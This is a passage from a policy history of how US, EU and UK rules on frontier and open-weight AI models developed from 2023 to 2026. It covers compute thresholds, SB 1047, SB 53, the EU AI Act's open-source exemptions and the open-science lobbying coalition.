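President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sinofsky had predicted such a reversal in 2023, when he complained that presidents keep reversing each other's orders. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Biden's order was in force for less than 15 months, and in that time nobody turned the reporting duty into a licence or lowered the general threshold.

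Even so, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has continued some of the monitoring by testing leading Chinese open-weight models, which is close to what NTIA recommended.

### California's SB 1047

The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold remained in use after the order ended. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post had expected this, arguing that the order mattered mostly because it put terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into official language, where later rules could use them.

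SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in early 2024, was the first serious test. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it went well beyond reporting. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The bill was much closer than Biden's order to what Ng had feared, though neither required a licence.

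On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener, supporting the bill's goals and its plan for a public computing service but asking for major changes (Mozilla, 2024). Their best argument was against making a developer responsible for some of what other people did with modified versions of its model, as the bill did. They compared this to making the developer of a word processor guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it.

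They also warned that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the compute threshold. This warning was less convincing because the letter did not mention the $100 million condition. Falling prices would eventually let a university reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the cost condition would then exempt it.

Surprisingly, they asked Wiener to broaden the bill's definition of an open-source model to include models released with legal or technical limits on use. A year earlier, EleutherAI had accused Meta of spreading misinformation by calling a model with such limits open source. They also suggested that Wiener work with the Open Source Initiative, whose definition rules out such limits.

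Andreessen Horowitz had sent Wiener a more hostile letter six days earlier. It said the bill would hinder investment, weaken American leadership and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry.

Wiener amended the bill that month, dropping the proposed state agency that would have adjusted the threshold. He also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety, which the three organisations had called open-ended, with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. Mozilla still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

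Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly matched the coalition's. He complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, which was the campaign's argument for regulating uses. But he also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for regulating more models, including open ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, so the veto is weak evidence of the open-source campaign's influence.

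### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Action Plan

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure but mainly requires disclosure. Developers of models above that figure must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require a shutdown switch or hold developers responsible for every altered copy, so a company can comply and still publish its weights.

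New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones, which most compute thresholds miss. The AI Alliance said this version would effectively block frontier open-source releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended law is much closer to SB 53.

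| Measure | Models covered | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 10<sup>23</sup> for biology | Report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> and $100 million | Prevent serious harm; audits; shutdown | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information; report incidents | In force |
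| RAISE Act, 2025 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Trump's order, 2026 | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Disclosure; audits and outside checks for the biggest developers | Not passed |

Ng predicted that the rules would keep getting heavier, which they did in 2024 but not in 2025. He also predicted that cheaper computing would bring small companies over the threshold, which has not happened so far. Instead, better training methods have kept most of Anthropic's 2026 models below the threshold, so SB 53's duty to publish information about each new frontier model would not apply to them.

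Federal policy meanwhile moved towards the campaign's position. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for a supportive environment for open models, citing their value to startups, research and American influence abroad. It said that developers should decide whether to publish their weights, and it backed wider access to computing for academics. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, celebrated a move from orders that "chilled innovation" to a plan with open source at its centre. They gave China's rapid progress as one reason for the change. The plan was a statement of policy, however, and a year later the administration was considering limits on Chinese open models.

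### Federal rules in 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models dropped the compute threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials decide which models the order covers through a classified test of each model's hacking ability. This avoids many of the problems with counting operations, but developers can't check for themselves whether a model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or the government defined the covered models too narrowly.

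Biden's order offered open developers nothing like the exemption in the White House's new vetting plan, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). But Biden's critics could at least argue about a public text, whereas the new framework remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

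Ng had attacked the 2023 order, but in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* he wrote more favorably about a White House order on frontier models, saying it promoted AI development while taking security into account. When officials held back Anthropic and OpenAI models that June, they used export controls and informal pressure, neither of which depended on a reporting rule like the one critics had opposed in 2023.

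Proposals in Congress would restore the threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft AI bill in June, soon after Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill. In July they put forward the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most powerful models.

The FRONTIER Act's lightest duties would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and heavier ones would depend on the developer's spending and revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a developer would need an annual audit once it had spent $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it would also need continuous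 assessment of its safety work by an outside organisation. The government would license those organisations, not the developers. The spending thresholds answer much of the old complaint about small firms, since no volunteer group spends $1 billion on AI development.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It does not count information as a catastrophic risk if people can already get something very similar from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore point to a textbook but not to another company's open model, so developers could not use earlier model releases to justify later ones.

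Publishing weights can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. A suspension would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

Oddly, the rule for updating the threshold would require officials to account for more efficient algorithms but allow them only to raise the threshold, never to lower it. This would protect open developers from the gradual expansion that Ng worried about, but the law would probably miss a growing number of dangerous models each year as algorithms improve.

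In September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A power to block releases would be much closer to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023 than Biden's reporting rule was.

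## The open-science coalition and the EU AI Act

While Congress was holding hearings in the summer of 2023, the European Union was finishing a binding law, the AI Act. Six organisations, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked the EU's negotiators to change particular duties that open-source developers could not meet. That autumn, the governments of France, Germany and Italy went much further and asked for codes of conduct to replace binding rules on foundation models. The two groups disagreed about what the law should do, though people often describe their efforts as one campaign.

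### Three versions of one law

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders usually see the working drafts only if they leak, which makes it hard to trace a change in the text to a particular lobbyist.

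The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated finished AI systems with high-risk uses, so an open model fell outside it until somebody built the model into such a system. The Council adopted its version in December 2022, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose AI too, but left the details to a later measure, to follow a consultation and an impact assessment, according to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022).

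Parliament went furthest. On 14 June 2023 its members voted by 499 to 28 for a text that regulated foundation models directly, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary. Article 28b of that text would have required anyone who provided a foundation model to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
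- check training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model throughout its development, with help from independent experts;
- make it possible to measure and log the model's use of energy;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to include safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. They would not have needed prior permission, but the European Parliament expressly applied the article to models under free and open-source licences.

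Parliament exempted other open-source "AI components" from most of the Act. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) explains in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* that it left out foundation models because of their potential power. According to one recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law, sharing components in an open repository did not count as putting them on the market. But recitals guide interpretation and do not override the articles, so a volunteer group could not be sure whether uploading a model would bring it under Article 28b.

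### LAION's letter

LAION, the German non-profit whose images Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion, had published a letter of objection on 28 April, before Parliament voted (*A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, 2023). The letter's supporters included a European network of AI laboratories, a German association of more than 400 companies and Robin Rombach, who helped create Stable Diffusion.

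LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked that open-source developers be able to comply with the Act at reasonable cost, with exemptions from rules meant for hosted services, and that requirements match a model's actual risk. It also asked the EU to build large public supercomputers for research, and to let scientists use them to test the highest-risk systems under strong security controls. This last request is in tension with the campaign's usual case for openness, because it accepts that some systems belong in a secure facility.

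Open Future, a European think tank that supports shared digital resources, agreed with much, but not all, of the letter. In *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), it argued that foundation models carry risks that nobody can fully address at the point of use, so the law had to impose some safeguards during development. It also warned that malicious developers might exploit a careless exemption.

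### The five requests of July 2023

On 26 July Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper proposing amendments to Parliament's text. GitHub had earlier asked for an exemption for open-source developers, according to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. The joint paper asked for less. Announcing it, Open Future's Paul Keller said that it explicitly did not propose a full exemption for open-source foundation models. Creative Commons acknowledged that open AI can put harmful uses within reach of more people.

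The six organisations first asked for a definition of "AI component". Parliament had exempted open-source components without defining them, so a developer could not tell whether the exemption covered a dataset, a training program or a set of weights.

They also wanted the Act to state clearly that collaborating on open components and posting them in public repositories creates no legal duties. Otherwise, someone who contributed an improvement to a shared project might become responsible for it as if it were a commercial product. The EU was already dealing with this problem in draft laws on software security and product liability, which exempted open-source software supplied outside commerce and made manufacturers who put the software into a product responsible for checking it.

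The coalition supported Parliament's plan for a European AI Office and wanted it to consult open-source developers, a position that would have surprised some of the campaign's American members. An office with technical staff could explain how the rules applied to projects that lawmakers had not considered.

Fourth, the coalition asked for permission to do limited testing "in real world conditions", which Parliament's exemption for research did not cover. Researchers often put a model online as an interactive demonstration so that the public can find its faults, and a strict reading could have made that illegal unless the model fully complied with the Act.

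Finally, EleutherAI and its partners asked for two levels of duties. Every foundation model put into service or on the market would need risk assessment, data checks, technical documentation and, if it was generative, the additional safeguards and copyright summary. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were offered commercially or that passed a threshold set by the AI Office. They did not say what the threshold should measure. Organisations that later criticised thresholds in California asked for this one because it would have reduced the number of developers subject to the remaining duties.

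Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face summed up the coalition's position for VentureBeat: "Openness by itself does not guarantee responsible development." He thought openness was necessary for responsible governance and that legal requirements should leave room for it.

### What EleutherAI said it could not do

The quality management system was the biggest obstacle. Such systems are normally designed for a finished product with a known purpose, and they require staff who understand both the law and the technology. EleutherAI published research models for others to adapt, and had neither such a product nor such staff. The coalition also feared that regulators would read the references to independent experts as a duty to hire auditors, although anyone could already inspect an open model for free.

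Keeping documents for ten years requires someone to remain responsible for them. EleutherAI was a volunteer group with no legal entity for almost three years, and many open projects break up well before ten years have passed since a release.

In a post announcing the joint paper, EleutherAI said it could not meet the requirement for energy records. It rented or borrowed its chips, and the cloud companies that owned them treated some of the relevant data as trade secrets.

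The same post used Pythia as an example. EleutherAI had released more than 5,000 versions of it, counting variations and partly trained snapshots, and believed that Parliament's text would require separate documentation, testing and reporting for each one. It said it could not do such a project again under those rules. Stability AI made a similar complaint about fine-tuned models in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, objecting that Parliament treated a small improvement to an existing model in the same way as a powerful new one.

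EleutherAI was probably reading the text too pessimistically in places. Article 28b did not classify each snapshot as a separate model, and a sensible regulator might have accepted one set of documents for all of Pythia. The article allowed developers to experiment with ways to meet the quality management requirement. It required models to be designed so that energy use could be measured and logged, but did not clearly require developers to report figures they had no access to. But a volunteer group can't afford a lawyer to argue these points, and the safest response to an unclear rule is not to publish. EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as well as it could and to publish what compliance cost.

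### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

European startups that built foundation models wanted a different result. Fortune (2023) reported that on 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, published a letter warning that Parliament's rules would drive companies and investors out of Europe. LeCun signed too. Cédric O, France's former digital affairs minister and by then a co-founder of Mistral, helped initiate the letter, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that investigates lobbying.

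O had changed his mind. As a minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from the United States. He now had a stake in a company that the rules would affect, and he sat on the French government's expert committee on AI along with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the French Senate that he and Mistral had influenced the government's position in order to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported.

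Mistral had access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory found that it met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after its founding. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI startup, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and senior officials between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the EU should regulate applications, not models, which became the German government's position.

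The timing and the similar wording make it likely that the startups had some influence on France and Germany, but they don't prove that the startups changed either government's mind. Both governments wanted European competitors to OpenAI and might have resisted the rules anyway.

In September 2023, LAION published *Towards a Transparent AI Future*, a second letter to Parliament, with LeCun among its supporters. The letter called for rules on applications, not on the underlying technology. That position is hard to reconcile with the joint paper LAION had signed eight weeks earlier, which accepted basic duties for all foundation models.

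After the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach with stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Those models came mostly from companies outside Europe. In November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a short position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

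They argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a public description of a model including its number of parameters, intended use, limits, and results from tests for bias and security. A European body could check the cards but could not punish anyone at first. Sanctions might follow after a period of observation if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem. Even then, a further study of what to do would have to come first.

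The governments also opposed any two-tier system. EleutherAI and its partners in the open-science coalition wanted binding duties for everyone and further duties for large or commercial models, while the governments wanted neither. The governments' paper does not mention open-source models, and its proposals would have helped companies that kept their weights private as much as those that published them.

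### The case for binding rules

The strongest opposition came from the small and medium-sized businesses the governments said they were protecting. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 of them, called for tiered regulation in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It argued that if foundation model developers had no binding duties, responsibility for compliance would shift to the smaller firms that used their models, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*.

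Suppose a company with 20 employees uses another developer's model to build software that screens job applicants. The Act treats such software as high-risk, so the company has to account for bias, but it has no access to the model's training data. Requiring the model's developer to supply information therefore saves the smaller company work. The alliance also wanted outside assessors to check the large models.

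Other business groups disagreed. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, published a statement from 33 digital industry bodies asking negotiators not to regulate European foundation models "out of existence". The statement cited Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees might spend well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market under the Act. That figure covers products, not foundation models, so it is at least as good evidence for the alliance's argument that users of models needed help.

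On 26 November the AI4People Institute, a research group on AI ethics, sent the three countries' leaders a letter titled *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). The institute warned that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety (Euronews, 2023). In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the March letter calling for a pause in AI training, argued against exempting foundation models.

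The Mozilla Foundation took a position between the two, proposing tiered duties for foundation models. Small companies and non-profits that released advanced open models could have applied for waivers from some of these duties. Mozilla opposed self-regulation, although Mistral's founders and the French digital minister had signed its statement on openness weeks earlier.

### What the final law exempts

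Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session of about 36 hours. A draft from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contained most of the final arrangement. It put square brackets around a requirement, still undecided, that developers of open models have a policy for complying with copyright law. The final Act did not exempt them from this requirement. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

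Under Article 2(12), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or are subject to its requirements to inform people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

Article 53 covers the models themselves, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and data summary remain compulsory.

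The data summary is a fairly modest requirement. According to the December draft, a developer should list the main data collections it used and describe the other sources in ordinary prose. This is still more than Meta disclosed about Llama 2, so the Act calls for information that many publishers of open weights had chosen not to disclose.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose this risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce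 the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

This is much less demanding than the licensing proposed in Washington, but the threshold is ten times lower. It covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but not more capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the older, weaker Llama faces stricter requirements unless the Commission designates the Chinese models.

| Request of July 2023 | Result in the final Act |
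|---|---|
| Define AI components | A recital describes them, but no article defines them |
| Keep open collaboration and repositories outside the Act | Mostly yes, through Article 2(12) and a recital on repositories |
| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | An AI Office inside the Commission, with outside advisers |
| Limited real-world testing for research | No, the research exemption still leaves it out |
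| Lighter duties for small and non-commercial models | Yes, in a different form |

The energy problem also largely disappeared. The December draft let a developer without energy data estimate consumption from the computing it had used. In the final Act, this estimate is part of the technical documentation, which developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to prepare.

### Who obtained the exemption

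The coalition has a stronger claim than the governments to credit for the provisions written specifically for open source. The Commission's 2021 proposal had none, and the governments did not request any in their joint November paper. Parliament's recitals on components and repositories followed years of lobbying by GitHub and others, and the final Act extended similar protection to foundation models. French officials may have asked for that extension privately, since Mistral was then publishing its weights.

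The exemption is more generous than the coalition had requested. EleutherAI and its partners had accepted risk assessments, data checks and technical documentation for all foundation models. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked at Hugging Face, called documentation "much needed" a week after the joint paper came out. The final Act imposes none of those three duties on an ordinary open model.

National governments were probably mostly responsible for that. Their resistance helped shorten the list of duties for all ordinary models, open or closed. Corporate Europe Observatory says the deal dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left mainly transparency rules. It also reports that GPT-4 was then the only model thought to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the heavier duties did not affect any European company at first.

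But the governments lost on their main demands. The final Act has binding rules, fines and two tiers. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reports that on 1 December the Commission and the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, both supported a two-tier approach. Their support mattered more than the coalition's July paper, which was one of several proposals for a similar approach.

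Mensch later told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. In February 2024 the company announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Mistral withheld the weights of its new flagship model at the same time, so the open-source exemption did not apply to it. The company benefited more from the lighter rules for all ordinary models than from the exemption.

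### Guidelines and a code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had published guidelines that settled several questions from 2023. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training the largest Pythia model took about a fifth of that compute. EleutherAI would therefore probably have no obligations under these rules for Pythia, a project it had feared it could never repeat.

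The guidelines also help people who fine-tune models. Fine-tuners become responsible as providers only if they use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even then, their duties cover only the modification. LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* attributes this limit to the Act's text.

The Commission does not count a licence as open source if it bans commercial use or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models do not qualify for the exemption, whatever their size. The old dispute over what counts as open source now has legal consequences. The Commission still allows narrow, proportionate limits for safety. BigScience's BLOOM, which the coalition had presented as a model of responsible openness, would need to rely on that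 allowance because its licence bans a list of uses.

A developer can also lose the exemption by charging money, but can generally sell optional services if the model itself remains free. This rule resembles the line the coalition had proposed between commercial and non-commercial models.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter requires strong protection against theft of a model's weights, but only until the developer publishes them, which resolves a conflict between the Act's security duty and open release.

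By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

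Industry influenced the code too. The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the largest technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The code and guidelines have only partly resolved EleutherAI's complaint that a small group could not work out its obligations under the Act. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, finds contradictions within the Act and between the Act, the code and the guidelines.

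### The omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in a package called the digital omnibus. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the resulting amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The amendments did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

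The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers open-source systems, because Article 2(12) does not exempt them from the Act's bans.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so Meta has until then for Llama 3.1 405B.

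The AI Office started small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That month Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. On 24 August the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

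In September a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a model's weights were already public, the Commission could still stop European companies from selling products based on it, but could not recall copies that had been downloaded.

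LAION's request for public computing power is still only partly met. The EU has begun to build "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that startups and researchers can use. *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, a later open letter from the Open Source Initiative, still called for reserved capacity and less bureaucratic access for open-source projects.

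## Open models in UK policy around the Bletchley summit

The campaign had no licensing bill to fight in Britain. The government had decided against new AI legislation before Altman testified in Washington, and kept to that decision even as ministers grew much more worried about frontier models. The British argument over open models took place mostly at the competition regulator and in the House of Lords.

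### The white paper of March 2023

The government set out its position in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 29 March 2023. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. They wanted rules to depend on how people used AI, since a chatbot that summarises an article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice. IBM made much the same argument to the US Senate in May.

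Foundation models didn't fit this plan well. The department admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it. It expected responsibility for harm to be especially hard to assign when models were open-source. Even so, it called specific action on foundation models "premature" and thought placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation.

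The department suggested one idea that the campaign would later dislike: monitoring language models by the compute used to train them, perhaps with a statutory reporting requirement above a certain size. It asked the public for views on this seven months before Biden's order created such a requirement. It also noted that compute would reveal less about who had access to powerful models if development became more open.

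### Sunak's turn towards frontier risk

In April the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which was supposed to build British capability and encourage the use of safe models. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and the government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it since 2019. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) traces these events and concludes that the government moved from balancing innovation and risk to focusing mainly on safety.

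Sunak had grown more concerned about AI safety but still did not want a law. On 26 October, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, he argued that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework", partly because competition pushed them to build quickly (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). But he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and study their risks.

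In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view of how well people understood AI "overly bleak". He pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. That is a good answer for risks such as biased hiring tools, but a weaker one for the dangers that most worried the summit's organisers, because even supporters of licensing admitted that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage.

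Sunak had reached the campaign's conclusion about legislation without using its arguments, and his speech did not mention open models. His plan suited closed developers better. He was proud that companies had given Britain privileged access to their models, and he wanted governments and companies to make sure AI systems were safe before release. Officials can freely test an open model once they have downloaded it, but before release they depend on the developer for access, as they do with a closed model.

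### Open release at the summit

The summit's papers mostly dealt with open release indirectly. Just before the summit, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of voluntary practices for developers that included securing a model's weights and monitoring its misuse. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer secure them and loses most of its ability to monitor misuse. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed on 1 November, does not mention open models. The next day, several governments and companies, including Meta, backed government testing of new models before and after release in a non-binding agreement.

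Mozilla's president complained after the summit about "nods" towards licensing, but these did not become a commitment. The governments also did not endorse open release, which the signatories of Mozilla's statement had hoped to defend.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave the Lords committee a more direct account of the government's view. If open models could be frozen in their current state, he said, "we would be very much in favour of it". He worried that the next generation would help malicious people. Nick Clegg had cited the weakness of current models to defend releasing Llama 2, while Camrose cited it to explain why the government could not promise to support later releases.

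### What the competition regulator found

Six weeks before the summit, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published its first review of the industry, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The regulator had consulted more than 70 developers, business users, academics and other organisations.

The review explains more clearly than most of the campaign's own documents how open models help competition. They make it cheaper to enter the market. The authority cited an estimate by the consultancy BCG that building a cutting-edge model cost at least $50 million to $90 million, while fine-tuning an existing one on a company's own complex data cost $1 million to $10 million or more. A company that downloads a model avoids most of the larger expense. Open models can also help latecomers catch up with the first companies in a market by letting them build on work that someone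 else has paid for.

The authority thought that open models might restrain closed developers even if they never reached the frontier. A retailer that wants to sort customer reviews, for example, doesn't need the most capable model. If a free one can do the job, the seller of a better one can't charge the retailer much more than the free one costs to run.

The authority was less sure that good open models would keep appearing. One prominent developer had told the authority that it intended to stop making foundation models after releasing several small ones. Investors might not pay for models that other people could use for free. Some licences, including Llama 2's, restricted what users could do. A company might also publish its models to attract developers and then stop. Meta's temporary retreat from open releases in 2026 showed that this worry was reasonable.

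The authority also gave some support to the campaign's argument about entrenchment, warning that overly burdensome regulation could "become a significant barrier to entry in its own right". This is better evidence than the same warning from Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, because the authority had no models or investments to protect. But the authority also noted that open models were more accessible to scammers and harder to keep to a consistent safety standard, and it thought regulation might be needed to balance competition against safety. It did not say where the balance lay, because safety was outside its remit.

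The authority proposed seven principles for the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Guiding the development of AI* and Clifford Chance's *AI foundation models* (2024), two law firms' summaries, they were:

- accountability of developers and of businesses that use their models;
- access to data, computing power, expertise and capital;
- diversity of business models, including open ones;
- choice for businesses in how they use models;
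- flexibility to switch models or use several;
- fair dealing, with no anti-competitive conduct;
- transparency about how companies use models and what the models' limits are.

The principles were not binding. The principle of diversity favoured keeping open models on the market, but not at the expense of closed ones. The principle of access covered chips and data, which publishing weights doesn't provide.

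By 2024 the authority feared that a few large technology companies were already dominating the market. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that it had begun the work curious and now had "real concerns", as Greenberg reported for the technology site DIGIT. The authority still regarded open models as an important competitive force, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will big tech dominate AI*.

In September 2024 Meta's Open Loop programme, which collects companies' and experts' views on proposed rules, began a British project with the consultancy Accenture on how the CMA's AI principles would work in practice. It published the results in *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Meta was organising feedback on principles meant to restrain companies like itself. It did put its name on the project, which is better than lobbying in private, and regulators do need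 to know whether companies can follow their guidance.

### The Lords hear from both sides

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry in the summer of 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses, received more than 900 pages of written evidence and published its report on 2 February 2024. The committee used the term "open access" because people disagreed about what counted as open source.

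Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the committee that weak competition policy had already left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that openness improved transparency and let a wider community improve the models. Moez Draief, who ran Mozilla.ai, described a "virtuous circle" in which more people could experiment with the technology.

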